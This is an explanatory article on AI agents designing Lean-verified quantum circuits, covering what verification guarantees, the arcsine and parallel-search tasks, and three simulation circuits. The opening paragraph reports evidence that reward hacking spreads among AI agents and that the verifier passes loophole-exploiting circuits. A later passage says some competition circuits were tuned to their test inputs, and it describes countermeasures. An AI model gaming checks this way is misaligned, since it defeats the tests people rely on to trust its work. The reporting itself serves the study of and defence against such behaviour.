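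Agents that share work may also learn shortcuts from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) presents evidence that reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the intended task, can spread in groups of AI agents. The verifier keeps invalid proofs out of the wiki, but it passes circuits that exploit a loophole in the specification, and agents can still read about shortcuts at a conference. Shirobokov and colleagues write that machine-checked proofs make open collaboration safe, but they did not test whether verified sharing prevents cheating from spreading.

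### What a passed check guarantees

If Lean and the Comparator work correctly, a submission that passes has a circuit that satisfies the specification's theorem at the stated cost. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), Lean's developers fixed a bug in the trusted core in July 2026 that could have let a malicious file prove any statement, even with the Comparator. Shirobokov and colleagues don't report any agent exploiting such a bug.

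The agents also proved that the photochemistry circuit exists without producing a full list of its gates. The circuit needs more than three million rotations, each with its own angle. The agents proved that suitable angles exist, and that sequences of Clifford and T gates exist that approximate the rotations closely enough. They could then prove the circuit's error and number of T gates without calculating the angles.

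Someone would have to calculate the rotation angles before a machine could run the circuit. A known method can do this in time that grows only moderately with the number of rotations, but nobody has done it for a circuit of this size. The baseline's angles haven't been calculated either, and it would need even more of them, so the comparison is still fair.

A pass also doesn't show that the specification captures the physics. For cytochrome P450, the Lean proof guarantees a root-mean-square error of at most 0.001 hartree relative to the energies of the compressed model, which replaces the full table of forces between electrons with a formula. The proof doesn't cover the error from the compression itself, for which the researchers rely on a separate numerical comparison. In that comparison, which used a standard approximate method, the compressed and full models agreed to within 0.00028 hartree.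 The difference is small, but it is more than a quarter of the permitted error, and it is an estimate rather than a proved limit.

The verifier doesn't check the baselines either. A mistake in a baseline would change the reported reduction but leave every proof valid. This is a realistic concern, because the researchers had to correct an error in the published cytochrome P450 estimate.

### Lean statements and claims in words

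Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, examine how a Lean proof can differ from the written mathematics it is supposed to support. In one example, they asked ChatGPT to translate into Lean a short proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The written proof incorrectly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². ChatGPT returned a proof that Lean accepted, but it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so it confirmed the theorem but not the written argument.

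Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. For example, one estimate in the written paper requires control of four additional derivatives of a function, while the Lean version requires five and is therefore weaker. They argue that the Lean proof establishes the final theorem but can't be used as evidence that the written proof is right. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

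This problem affects the quantum project less because the Lean file is itself the proof, not a translation of a written one. The file also defines the circuit. Lean doesn't check the researchers' explanations of why the new circuits need fewer gates, but the proved gate counts don't depend on them.

The specifications are more vulnerable, because people had to express a physical problem in Lean. Bastounis and colleagues show that a definition can change the meaning of a statement without causing an error. In Lean, the function that finds the smallest number in a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A file can therefore contain valid proofs about a "smallest number" that doesn't exist.

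A specification for a physical simulation could go wrong in much the same way. Lean's mathematics library defines division by zero as zero, and the energy of two charges depends on 1 divided by the distance between them. With that formula alone, two electrons at the same grid point would have no repulsion, although repulsion should be strongest there, and Lean would give no warning. The photochemistry specification avoids this by treating such electrons as one grid spacing apart.

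Zhang and colleagues give other examples of statements that need human review. After mathematicians clarified what one of Paul Erdős's problems meant, they needed a second proof. An audit of Lean benchmarks found mistranslated problems and statements that were trivially true. In quantum computing, a specification could understate an algorithm's gate count by treating a large subroutine as a single basic gate. Agents in the Google project couldn't add such a gate because the verifier would detect the changed definition. However, the verifier would not catch the same mistake in the researchers' own specification.

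Shirobokov and colleagues say that to trust a result, researchers "need only audit the physical model and cost conventions" of its specification. This is a strong answer to the worry that nobody can read thousands of lines of AI-written proof, because if the specification is right, it doesn't matter how long or obscure the proof is.

It gives weaker protection against the possibility that the specification itself is wrong, because then the audit is the main safeguard. The Toffoli loophole shows that experts can miss a flaw on the first reading. They also have to understand the library definitions that the specification uses.

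Another AI system may not yet be reliable enough to do the audit. Bastounis and colleagues describe a 2026 project in which Meta said it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, relying mostly on AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. Meta reported formalizing 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy, who examined them, could not find one without a fatal error.

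Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can faithfully translate every mathematical text into Lean. Some texts define a number that may not exist, and no program can decide in every case whether it does. This doesn't stop experts, inside or outside Google, from checking the five published specifications.

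## Arcsine and parallel search: one circuit that can be tested and one that must be proved

Of the five problems, the arcsine is the easiest to check without a proof. An ordinary computer can run many arcsine circuits on one input after another, so Shirobokov and colleagues used tests for the first part of the arcsine search and Lean for the rest. Parallel search is the hardest to check without a proof, because the agents had to show that their programs work on lists of any sufficiently large size, which no number of tests can establish.

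### The arcsine task

The arcsine turns a sine back into an angle. The sine of 30 degrees is 1/2, so the arcsine of 1/2 is 30 degrees, or about 0.5236 in radians. Quantum algorithms often calculate the amplitude a qubit should have and then need the arcsine to find the rotation angle that produces it. They do this when they load a probability distribution or solve systems of linear equations, and the arcsine often accounts for most of the T gates in such a step.

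The specification uses 25-bit numbers, with one bit for the sign, one for the whole-number part and 23 for the fraction. The circuit leaves the input y unchanged and adds an approximation of arcsin(y) to a second register, which may already hold any number b. The error limit of 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ is slightly more than 2⁻²³ (about 1.19 × 10⁻⁷), the smallest step the format can represent.

The arcsine is hard to compute near y = 1, where it becomes very steep. Lowering y from 1 by one step changes the arcsine by 4,096 steps. A single polynomial for the whole range would need a very high degree to fit the steep part, and methods that approach the answer by repeated shifts and additions need long chains of arithmetic.

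### Why kickmix circuits are quick to test

*ECDSA.Fail* (2026), a paper about a public circuit-design competition, defines kickmix circuits by three kinds of operation. Reversible gates, such as the CNOT and Toffoli gates, turn one string of bits into another. Phase gates keep the string the same but can change the sign of its amplitude. Measurements erase temporary values, and further phase gates correct any unwanted sign changes that result.

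A kickmix circuit that starts with one bit string still has one bit string after every gate, so a simulator has to store only one bit per qubit and one phase.

The phase lets the simulator catch errors that would matter only in a superposition. *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations* (Khattar, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the simulator picks each measurement result at random and flips the sign if both the result and the erased value are 1. If the circuit omits the correction, the final sign is wrong in half of the tests in which the erased value was 1.

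The simulator that Khattar and colleagues released processes about 60 billion instructions per second on one processor core. At that speed, testing a circuit of 10,000 instructions on all 16,777,217 values of y would take about three seconds. Testing each y with every possible b would take about three years and would cover only one set of measurement results for each pair.

Random tests are much quicker but give a weaker guarantee. Khattar and colleagues calculate that a circuit that passes 102,400 random tests almost certainly fails on fewer than 0.1% of inputs. But a quantum algorithm uses many inputs at once, so a failure rate of 0.1% could still change the probability of a measurement result by up to six percentage points. Guaranteeing a change of at most one point would take about 3.5 million tests. The test inputs must also follow the same distribution as the algorithm's inputs.

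Random tests can also miss errors in rare special cases. The agents' arcsine circuit handles |y| = 1 separately. If it were wrong only at y = 1, it would pass 102,400 random tests more than 99% of the time. Testing every y would catch the error, but that is possible only because the input has so few bits.

### From tests to proofs

The agents began with kickmix circuits. They then took the best one and continued working on it in Lean, at first with gates that kickmix could also have handled.

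| Stage | Logical qubits | T gates | Q × T | Reduction from the 2018 baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kickmix search | 102 | 4,884 | 498,168 | 217× |
| Lean, kickmix-compatible gates | 100 | 4,152 | 415,200 | 260× |
| Lean, all Clifford and T gates | 100 | 3,698 | 369,800 | 292× |

Testing alone was enough for a 217-fold reduction. The work in Lean gave a further 26% reduction, and nearly two-thirds of that came from circuits that kickmix can express. A longer kickmix search might have found those circuits too, but Shirobokov and colleagues don't report trying one. Only the final 11% reduction depended on gates outside kickmix.

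The arcsine search is therefore good evidence that proofs can improve on a tested circuit, but weak evidence that a search for arithmetic circuits needs proofs from the start. The proof is also useful because it covers every y, every b and every measurement result.

### How the arcsine circuit works

The arcsine of −y is minus the arcsine of y, so the circuit works with |y| and restores the sign at the end. For small inputs, the arcsine is close to the input; for example, arcsin(0.1) is about 0.10017. The circuit therefore adds |y| directly and approximates only the remainder, which is about 0.00017 for an input of 0.1.

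It divides the range from 0 to 1 into 440 intervals and approximates the remainder on each one by a quadratic,

A + Bt + Ct²,

where t is the position within the interval. The width of an interval is roughly proportional to its distance from 1, so the intervals are narrowest where the arcsine is steepest.

To find the right interval, the circuit counts the leading zeros in the binary form of 1 − |y|. More zeros mean that |y| is closer to 1. The circuit then shifts the remaining bits left by that many places to get t. The interval's number has nine bits, but six of them are the leading bits of t, and a seventh replaces a bit of |y| that the circuit can recompute. Storing the number therefore takes only two extra ancillas.

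Next, the circuit looks up A, B and C for that interval and adds the quadratic to b. It first adds the 19 highest bits of A, then erases them to free their qubits for the rest of the calculation. Reusing qubits in this way lets the circuit run with 50 ancillas in addition to the 50 qubits that hold y and b.

The lookup is where the gates outside kickmix helped. Each bit of a coefficient is a fixed function of the interval's number, whose bits are s₁, s₂ and so on. Any such function can take a form like

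s₁s₄ ⊕ s₂s₃s₇ ⊕ s₅,

where ⊕ means that the result is 1 if an odd number of the terms are 1. Combining the terms takes only Clifford gates, but each multiplication of two bits is an AND operation, which takes four T gates.

The final circuit does most of this computation in 41 inner-product blocks. Each block puts the coefficient qubit in an equal superposition of 0 and 1, then uses T gates and their inverses to give the two parts the same sign if the coefficient bit should be 0 and opposite signs if it should be 1. A Hadamard gate then converts the relative sign into a definite 0 or 1.

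A block that combines r products of two bits takes 2r + 2 T gates, whereas separate AND operations would take 4r. For seven products, that is 16 instead of 28. The 41 blocks combine 256 products with 594 T gates instead of 1,024. Each block leaves an unwanted sign that depends on the interval, but Clifford gates can remove it.

The blocks write directly into the coefficient qubits and need no workspace of their own. This let the agents postpone more of B and C until after the circuit had erased the high bits of A. Together, the changes reduced the number of T gates for looking up and adding coefficients from 1,348 to 894.

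Kickmix can't express an inner-product block because the coefficient qubit is in a superposition of 0 and 1 while the block runs. A somewhat more general simulator might still be able to simulate these blocks, since each one puts only one new qubit in superposition and then returns it to a definite value. These circuits are harder to test than kickmix circuits, but they can probably still be tested.

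### How much of the 290× reduction holds up

The 2018 baseline uses a cubic polynomial for inputs between −0.5 and 0.5. For larger ones it relies on the identity

arcsin(y) = π/2 − 2 arcsin(√((1 − y)/2)),

which brings the input back into the range of the polynomial but requires a square root. The square root takes 69% of the baseline's Toffoli gates.

The comparison favors the baseline because its resource estimate is only a lower bound and its largest error, about 10⁻⁶, is eight times the agents' limit.

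Its age works in the other direction. The newer square-root circuit that Shirobokov and colleagues mention in their footnote comes from an October 2026 paper by Khattar and colleagues. It computes 1/√x with 7,735 Toffoli gates and 260 qubits. The threefold cut that the footnote allows for would leave a reduction of about 97×, but substituting the published counts directly gives a slightly higher figure. The new baseline would cost

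(34,608 + 7,735) × 4 × 260 = 44,036,720,

or 119 times as much as the agents' circuit. This leaves out the multiplication that turns 1/√x into √x, so the true ratio would be a little higher still.

A reduction of roughly 100× is therefore a better estimate of the improvement over what experts could have assembled from published parts. Five of the six people who wrote the October paper also worked on the Google DeepMind project, so the team knew this part well. Even 100× may be too high, because the 2018 polynomial would then make up more than 80% of the gates, and nobody has tried to modernize it for this comparison.

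The researchers did run the code for a more recent method, a 2024 design called quantum CORDIC. On the same kind of input, its largest error was 9 × 10⁻³, which is 72,000 times the limit.

### Other searches that rely on tests

Language models had already found good arithmetic circuits with feedback from kickmix tests. In March 2026, researchers used kickmix circuits to estimate what a quantum computer would need to break the elliptic-curve cryptography that protects some cryptocurrencies. They kept their circuits secret for security reasons but released the simulator and tests. A public competition, ecdsa.fail, then used the tests to score new designs. According to Khattar and colleagues, more than 100 people took part, most without a background in quantum computing, and their coding agents cut the number of Toffoli gates by roughly half.

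Gu and colleagues used a similar method and improved both qubit and Toffoli gate counts in seven of eight tasks. In the eighth, the search found a new design for modular inversion. The modular inverse of 3 with respect to 7 is 5, because 3 × 5 = 15 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. Algorithms for finding inverses make many choices, and a reversible circuit normally has to keep a record of them. 林承志 (2026) explains in the Chinese-language news report *Claude提出新量子電路，如何省下計算過程的「草稿」？* that the new circuit saves qubits by working out some of the earlier choices from the values it still holds. The model, Claude Mythos 5, ran for about 53 hours on a related task, adding points on an elliptic curve, and people occasionally told it to explore more widely.

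Khattar and colleagues prepared three more problems for a competition on the website Kaggle, with $150,000 in prizes. One is calculating 1/√x, which accounts for much of the work in fusion simulations. They say their agents have beaten the published circuits, but they are withholding the agents' solutions until the competition ends.

Searches of this kind can produce circuits that pass the tests but aren't good. Crichigno and Flammia (2026), in *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents*, point out that some approximate circuits from ecdsa.fail were tuned to the inputs used to test them. Khattar and colleagues make such tuning harder by generating the test inputs from the submitted circuit file and a secret value, so any change to the file produces a new set of tests.

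Crichigno and Flammia instead chose problems for which a program can check every solution exactly. In one, agents had to move qubits around a 64-qubit grid so that the right ones could interact. A program can verify a plan for this by replaying the moves, without simulating a quantum state. The agents used 73% fewer swaps than the standard method, but that method was a weak baseline because a simple rule had beaten it before any agent took part.

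Their most useful lesson for the Google project may be how they tested the checker. Before the search began, the checker had to reject a set of deliberately broken solutions. One early version compared only the phases of a circuit, so a circuit that skipped its uncomputation would have passed while using half the resources a correct one needs. The Toffoli loophole in the Google project was a similar mistake, and broken examples might have exposed it earlier.

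Exact checks also work for circuits made only of Clifford gates. *Agentic AI for Discovering Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits* (2026) uses these checks to search for circuits on physical qubits and to verify that they tolerate errors.

Sharma and Lau (2026) combined tests with proof in *Reducing the arithmetic cost of quantum derivative pricing with language-model circuit design*, using Claude to design circuits that calculate the payoffs of financial contracts. For one contract, the number of qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates fell by a factor of 2.39, and they proved that the circuit carries out its whole-number arithmetic correctly for every input. But that arithmetic only approximates the contract, so they needed a separate calculation to show that the error rarely exceeds the permitted amount. Google's specification for the arcsine avoids this separate step because it compares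 the circuit's output with the true arcsine.

Sharma and Lau also found that a good design may not carry over to a slightly different problem. When they changed the volatility and correlation of the assets, the adapted circuit lost its advantage, and a new search recovered a saving of only 1.35×.

### Grover's algorithm

All these methods depend on structure that makes a circuit easy to check. Search programs have no such structure, because they spread amplitude over a whole list and make it interfere.

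Suppose a list has four items, one of them marked. Grover's algorithm starts with an amplitude of 1/2 for every item. A query flips the sign of the marked item's amplitude to −1/2, so the four amplitudes now average 1/4. The next operation, diffusion, reflects each amplitude a about this average by replacing it with 2 × 1/4 − a. The unmarked amplitudes become 0 and the marked one becomes 1, so a measurement finds the marked item with certainty after one query.

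On a longer list, each round moves only a little amplitude to the marked items. With k marked items among N, it takes about

(π/4) × √(N/k)

rounds before a measurement is almost certain to find one. For one marked item among a million, that is about 785 queries. An ordinary computer needs about 500,000 on average.

No quantum algorithm can avoid the growth with √N, so the agents could improve only the constant in front of it. People had already lowered this constant for single queries. The last few rounds of Grover's algorithm add little to the chance of success. In 1998, Boyer, Brassard, Høyer and Tapp showed that stopping after 74% of the rounds, when a measurement succeeds 84.5% of the time, and starting again after a failure reduces the average number of queries to 0.879 times the standard number.

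Fang and Heunen lowered the figure to 0.818 in 2026. Their method runs half the usual rounds and then makes a series of weak measurements. Each has only a small chance of finding a marked item, but a miss hardly disturbs the superposition. One diffusion step restores it, so the search never has to start again.

### Why parallel search needs a proof

In parallel search, an algorithm makes up to m queries at once in each round, and the list has k targets (marked items). The researchers set m and k each to every power of two from 1 to 1,024, which gives 11 × 11 = 121 settings. For each setting, the agents wrote one program to find any single target and another to find all of them.

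The score compares a program's expected number of rounds with a fixed reference based on standard Grover searches. To claim a score of 0.818, for example, the agents had to prove in Lean that the program needs at most 0.818 times the reference number of rounds on every sufficiently large list. The theorem covers the average over all target positions, but a program can shuffle the list without adding rounds, so no arrangement is worse than the average.

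Simulation helps little here. With 1,024 queries per round and a list of only 2,048 items, the query registers alone would need 12,288 qubits. Smaller cases can be simulated, but a program that does well on short lists may do worse on long ones.

The theorem doesn't specify how large "sufficiently large" is. It shows which program is better once lists are long enough, but it guarantees nothing about a list of, say, a million items.

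| Task | Setting | Best earlier method | Agents' programs | Reduction in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one | One query per round, or one target | 0.818 | 0.818 | None |
| Find one | At least two of each | 0.942 to 0.997 | 0.818 | Up to 1.22× |
| Find all | One target | 0.818 | 0.818 | None |
| Find all | At least two targets | 0.060 to 0.955 | 0.024 to 0.818 | Up to 2.57× |

### Finding one target

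When there is only one target, a program can divide the list into m blocks and search them all at the same time. This doesn't work when there are several targets, because the number in each block is unknown. A block with more targets needs fewer rounds, and running too many rounds moves amplitude away from the targets.

The best earlier method, by Gingrich, Williams and Cerf, avoids this by running m independent searches over the whole list. But the searches don't interfere with one another, and the score gets worse as m grows, from 0.942 for two queries to 0.997 for 1,024.

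The agents' program treats the m candidates as one combined item. A parallel query flips the sign once for every target among them, so the sign is negative when the number of targets is odd. On a long list, an odd number of targets is nearly always exactly one. The program can therefore run a single Grover-style search over combinations, where about mk in every N are marked, and finish with Fang and Heunen's weak measurements. This extends their score of 0.818 to every setting.

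### Finding all the targets

Grover and Radhakrishnan's earlier method for finding every target divides the list into m random blocks. It runs a series of searches on each block, the first designed for a certain number of targets and each later one for one fewer, down to a single target. If a block contains two targets, the searches designed for four and three may find one or both of them. If both remain, the search designed for two is certain to find one, and the search designed for one finds the other. The disadvantage is that blocks with few targets have to wait while those with many finish.

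Grover and Radhakrishnan didn't give exact numbers of rounds for collecting the last few targets, so Shirobokov and colleagues completed the method with their own schedule. The 2.57× reduction is measured against that schedule, and a better schedule would make the reduction smaller.

Some of the agents' programs combine published methods in new ways. One suits cases where the number of targets is about the square root of the number of blocks. It first searches each block as if the block held at most one target. Any target it misses probably shares a block with one it found, so the program searches only those blocks again, using all m queries. With 32 targets in 1,024 blocks, the chance that any two share a block is about 39%, so there is usually little left to search. Another program runs m weakly measured searches side by side and, when one finds a target, restarts only that search.

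Other programs change what happens to the quantum state during the search. The strongest of these works when there are at least as many queries per round as targets. It starts with a superposition of all sets of m items. One parallel query flips the sign of each set that contains an odd number of targets not yet found. The program then applies a fixed operation that moves amplitude between sets that differ by a single item, which are neighbors in a network called a Johnson graph. Alternating these two steps moves amplitude from sets with no targets toward sets that contain all k of them. A measurement then reveals how many targets the set contains, and further searches collect any that are missing.

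Because the targets enter the set together, the program doesn't have to find them one at a time. The reference for 1,024 targets is based on finding them one at a time, and is about 63 times the number of rounds for one target. One pass of the new method takes fewer than √(N/m) rounds, or about 2% of that reference. This explains how a score can be as low as 0.024, although earlier methods also score far below 1 in some settings.

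Earlier parallel algorithms walked through sets in this way, but for other kinds of problems, so Shirobokov and colleagues reasonably list the walk among the new mechanisms. They report only the combined reductions because several mechanisms may work together, so readers can't tell how much of the 2.57× comes from new ideas and how much from new combinations of old ones.

The score doesn't count work done between queries. The walk needs a complicated operation on all m registers after every query, whereas the earlier methods mostly run ordinary Grover steps on each register.

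The walk also needs one machine that can entangle all the registers. The earlier methods, one by Gingrich, Williams and Cerf and the other by Grover and Radhakrishnan, can run on m smaller quantum computers that exchange only ordinary measurement results, so they would still be the better choice for someone with many small machines.

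## Three scientific simulations: which circuit changes cut the cost

The circuits for fusion, photochemistry and cytochrome P450 each repeat one block of operations, the walk step, tens of thousands to millions of times. Everything else they do takes few gates by comparison, so the cost is close to

Q × T ≈ qubits × walk steps × T gates per step.

The agents lowered different factors in each problem.

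### Walk steps and λ

A simulation has to bring the Hamiltonian H into a circuit, but a circuit applies unitary operations and H usually isn't one. Designers therefore write H as a weighted sum of unitary operations. Suppose a one-qubit system has H = 3Z + X, where X is the NOT gate and Z flips the sign of the amplitude for 1. The circuit puts an ancilla in a superposition that would give 0 with probability 3/4 and 1 with probability 1/4. It applies Z to the qubit where the ancilla is 0 and X where it is 1, then reverses the preparation of the ancilla. In the part of the state where the ancilla is back at 0, the circuit has applied

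(3/4)Z + (1/4)X = H/4.

The 4 is λ, the sum of the absolute weights. A walk step carries out this procedure and then flips the sign of every part of the state in which the ancilla isn't 0. Those parts can interfere in later steps, so the circuit doesn't have to discard them.

Between walk steps, the circuit rotates an extra qubit by angles chosen in advance. With the right angles, d steps apply a polynomial of degree d in H/λ. To simulate the system for a time t, this polynomial has to approximate e^(−iHt) for every energy from −λ to λ. A larger λ or a longer time makes the function oscillate more, so the polynomial needs a higher degree. The number of steps is close to λt.

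The accuracy requirement adds little computation. The error limit accounts for only about 800 of the 9.6 million steps in an average run of the fusion baseline. *Efficient Simulation of Pre-Born-Oppenheimer Dynamics on a Quantum Computer* (Pocrnic, Loaiza and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for the photochemistry problem, where an error limit a billion times stricter would raise the number of Toffoli gates by only about half.

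The cytochrome P450 circuit measures an energy instead of simulating how a system changes over time, but the number of steps it needs also depends on λ. Each step adds a phase φ, related to the energy E by E = λ cos φ, and measuring E to within ε takes about πλ/(2ε) steps.

| Simulation | Walk steps | T gates per step | Qubits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion, average run | 9.60 million → 747,000 | 99,920 → about 141,500 | 5,650 → 4,338 |
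| Photochemistry | 8.93 million → 3.33 million | about 90,000 → 30,200 | 6,198 → 6,033 |
| Cytochrome P450 | about 49,100 → 47,487 | 46,068 → about 27,600 | 481 → 333 |

### Fusion stopping power

Each fusion run ends with a measurement of the alpha particle's kinetic energy. The rate at which this energy falls over the ten flight times gives the stopping power.

The baseline comes from the study that also supplied the physical model. Its preprint, *Quantum computation of stopping power for inertial fusion target design* (Rubin, Berry and colleagues, 2023), gives a λ of 1,744,784 hartree, 24,980 Toffoli gates per walk step and 5,650 qubits. Shirobokov and colleagues used these three numbers and recalculated the number of steps, which gave 1.20 × 10¹⁴ Toffoli gates for all 500 runs.

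The preprint's total for this method is 1.99 × 10¹⁷, more than a thousand times the recalculated baseline. The lower figure looks right, since even the preprint's formula, which counts twice as many steps, gives only about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ with these inputs. If the researchers had used the preprint's total, they could have reported a reduction of almost 20,000× instead of 11.8×. The preprint's second method, which alternates between short periods of free motion and interaction, needs 1.40 × 10¹⁵ Toffoli gates, 11.7 times the recalculated baseline.

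#### Using Pauli exclusion to lower λ

In the baseline, each of the 47,088 electron-proton pairs and 23,653 electron-electron pairs adds 22.53 hartree to λ. Together, these pairs account for 91% of λ.

The baseline describes the particles by their momenta, so a force between two particles appears as a long sum over all the momentum they might exchange. The agents' circuit uses a quantum Fourier transform to convert the electrons' momenta into positions on a grid, where the force depends only on where the particles are. After applying the forces, the circuit converts the positions back into momenta, which make kinetic energy easy to calculate.

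This change alone halves each pair's contribution, to 11.3 hartree, but the extra gates for working with positions cancel the saving. The benefit comes from the operations that having the positions makes possible.

λ has to cover every state the qubits can represent. That includes states with all 218 electrons on one grid point beside a proton, where the attraction would be 218 times that of a single electron. Real electrons can't do this. By the Pauli exclusion principle, they obey the limit of two per point described earlier, and the specification covers only states that obey it.

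Suppose n electrons sit on a point where a proton attracts each of them with strength v. The energy is then −vn. To apply it, the circuit splits an ancilla into two branches. Each electron on the point multiplies one branch by i and the other by −i, and the average of the two is

(iⁿ + (−i)ⁿ)/2 = cos(πn/2).

For n = 0, 1 and 2, the cosine is 1, 0 and −1, which equals 1 − n. Multiplying by v gives v − vn, the correct energy plus a constant that no measurement can detect. For three electrons, the cosine is 0 instead of −2, so the energy is wrong. But the cosine always stays between −1 and 1, so the point adds v to λ only once, instead of once for every possible electron. For repulsion between electrons, the circuit uses the opposite sign.

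The subroutine takes many gates because it has to compare every electron with each nearby grid point, so it is worth using only where the force is strong. The circuit therefore splits the interaction at 1.4 hartree, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.03 nanometers. It uses the subroutine for the short-range part and treats the long-range part pair by pair. The long-range part adds 0.74 hartree per pair, about a thirtieth of the original 22.53.

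With these changes, λ falls to about 135,600 hartree and the number of steps falls by a factor of 12.8.

#### Keeping the total momentum

The circuit also handles the protons more efficiently. They usually lie between grid points, so to apply a proton's force, the circuit shifts all the electrons until the proton is on a grid point, then shifts them back. In the momentum representation, a shift is just a phase that depends on the electrons' total momentum.

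The agents' earlier designs added up all 218 electron momenta four times in every walk step, which used about a fifth of the step's T gates. Forces between electrons leave their total momentum unchanged, because whatever one electron gains, the other loses. Only the protons and the alpha particle can change it, and the circuit applies their forces in the part of the step that uses positions. The final circuit therefore keeps the total between steps. It clears the total just before the position part and calculates it again afterwards, so it needs half as many sums.

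Storing the total takes 42 qubits, 14 for each of the three directions. In each direction the total lies between −6,758 and 6,758 (218 × 31), which needs 13 bits and a sign bit. These qubits add about 1% to the size of the circuit, and the change removes 10% of the T gates per step.

The finished walk step still has 1.42 times as many T gates as the baseline's. The number of workspace qubits falls from 1,702 to 390. They consist of the 42 for the total momentum, 48 for a phase-gradient state, 87 for control and data, and the shared pool of 213. Combining the three factors gives

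12.8 × 1.30 / 1.42 ≈ 11.7,

or 11.8 before rounding.

#### What was new in the fusion circuit

Switching between momentum and position was already standard. Rubin and colleagues do it in their second method, as do Pocrnic and colleagues for photochemistry. Designers had also lowered λ before by changing H for states that don't matter. *Faster quantum chemistry simulations on a quantum computer with improved tensor factorization* (Caesura, Cortes and colleagues, 2025) adds a term to the cytochrome P450 Hamiltonian that is zero when the number of electrons is right, so it changes the energies only when the number is wrong. With this method, λ fell from 388.9 to 130.9 hartree.

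The agents' version uses the limit on electrons at each point instead of the total number of electrons. Shirobokov and colleagues present this change as the circuit's main innovation and cite no earlier circuit that does it. Of the large changes in the three simulations, it is the most likely to be new.

The agents greatly reduced λ in exchange for a longer step. Rubin and colleagues, whose method was the baseline, had considered a different direction. By their formula, moving the selected electrons into and out of working registers takes about two-thirds of the gates in each step, and they thought further improvement there was unlikely within their method.

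### Photochemistry

Chemists usually treat atomic nuclei as fixed while they calculate what the electrons do, because nuclei are much heavier and move more slowly. This Born–Oppenheimer approximation can fail after a molecule absorbs light, when electrons and nuclei may move on similar timescales. In *Polynomial-time quantum algorithm for the simulation of chemical dynamics*, Kassal (2008) argued that a quantum computer doesn't need the approximation, and that simulating the electrons and nuclei together would be more efficient for reactions with more than about four atoms.

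The molecule in this problem, C₂₃H₂₀N₃O, resembles ones that chemists have proposed for harvesting sunlight. Light moves electrons and protons within it. Because the protons can tunnel through energy barriers, a simulation has to treat them quantum mechanically, as it does the electrons.

The baseline comes from February 2026, when Pocrnic and colleagues estimated that simulating one femtosecond would take 2.73 × 10¹¹ Toffoli gates on 6,198 qubits, or a Q × T of 6.77 × 10¹⁵. For a smaller reaction that others had studied, their method needed less than a tenth as many Toffoli gates as the best earlier method. Shirobokov and colleagues used a later proof to strengthen this baseline, lowering the number of steps from 12.1 million to 8.93 million and Q × T to 4.98 × 10¹⁵.

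Pocrnic and colleagues also published a breakdown of the gates in each step. Three parts of the step use nearly all the gates, and the agents replaced all three.

| Part of a walk step | Baseline T gates | New T gates |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing the selected particles together | 46,800 | 25,102 |
| Preparing the weights | 22,500 | 1,256 |
| Calculating 1/r | 19,800 | 3,060 |
| Kinetic energy and reflection | about 900 | 698 |

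#### Copying instead of swapping

A walk step puts the choice of particle pair in superposition and applies a single interaction circuit to whichever pair each branch has selected, rather than working through the pairs one at a time. In the baseline, that circuit acts on two fixed groups of qubits, so the step has to swap the selected particles into those qubits, apply the interaction and swap them back. Any particle could be selected, so both rounds of swaps have to include all 234 particles.

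The electric force depends on the particles' positions but doesn't change them while it acts. The agents' circuit therefore copies the selected coordinates into ancillas and leaves the originals in place. It then erases the copies by measurement, as circuits do with the result of an AND operation. Copying takes 24,194 T gates, and erasing takes 908.

Earlier designs calculated kinetic energy by copying and erasing single bits of a particle's momentum in this way. The agents extended the method to the positions of pairs of interacting particles. Copying now uses 83% of the T gates in a step, so it is the obvious target for the next improvement.

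#### Getting 1/r from an average

The energy of two charges is proportional to 1/r, where r is the distance between them. The circuit can easily calculate r² from the coordinates, but taking a square root and dividing would need many more gates.

The baseline avoids both with an ancilla register in an equal superposition of the numbers m from 0 to M − 1. The branch for each m gets a plus sign if m²r² is less than M². The remaining branches get alternating signs, so they cancel. If M is 8 and r is 4 grid spacings, m = 0 and m = 1 count as +1, the other six cancel, and the average is 2/8, which is 1/r. An accurate result needs a much larger M, and multiplying m² by r² then takes most of the gates.

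The agents' circuit also produces 1/r as an average, but without that multiplication. It divides the range of r² into intervals and rescales the position within an interval to a number x between 0 and 1. On each interval it approximates 1/r by

w₀(1 − x)³ + 3w₁x(1 − x)² + 3w₂x²(1 − x) + w₃x³,

which mathematicians call a Bernstein polynomial. The four coefficients w₀ to w₃ come from a table with 512 entries.

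If you draw three random numbers between 0 and 1, the probabilities that 0, 1, 2 or 3 of them are below x are exactly the factors that multiply the polynomial's four coefficients. When x is 1/2, for example, they are 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. The circuit can therefore compare x with three registers, count how many hold a smaller number and look up the coefficient for that count, without calculating x² or x³.

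The three registers are in equal superpositions, and the walk step averages over their branches without making a random draw, just as it averaged Z and X in the one-qubit example. This part uses less than a sixth of the baseline's T gates. Statisticians already knew how to sample Bernstein polynomials this way on ordinary computers, and the agents adapted the method to a quantum circuit.

#### Assigning charges by logic

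The circuit also has to weight each nucleus by its charge. A carbon nucleus has six times the charge of a hydrogen nucleus, so it attracts an electron six times as strongly. The baseline does this by preparing a superposition with unequal weights, using a table of probabilities and further operations to make the preparation succeed almost every time.

The new circuit prepares a superposition with equal weights and uses ordinary reversible logic to assign six branches to each carbon nucleus, one to each hydrogen, seven to each nitrogen and eight to the oxygen. Every branch then applies the force of a single unit of charge. This works because nuclear charges are small whole numbers. Others had proposed the method for both fixed and moving nuclei, and the agents extended it to all the weights in the sum. The new circuit achieved the largest relative reduction in T gates of the three, from 22,500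 to 1,256.

#### How much came from the circuit

These changes reduce T per walk step by a factor of about three. The number of steps also falls by a factor of 2.7, because λ drops from 216,000 to 80,450 hartree. With 3% fewer qubits as well, Q × T falls from 4.98 × 10¹⁵ to 6.06 × 10¹⁴, the reported 8.22× reduction.

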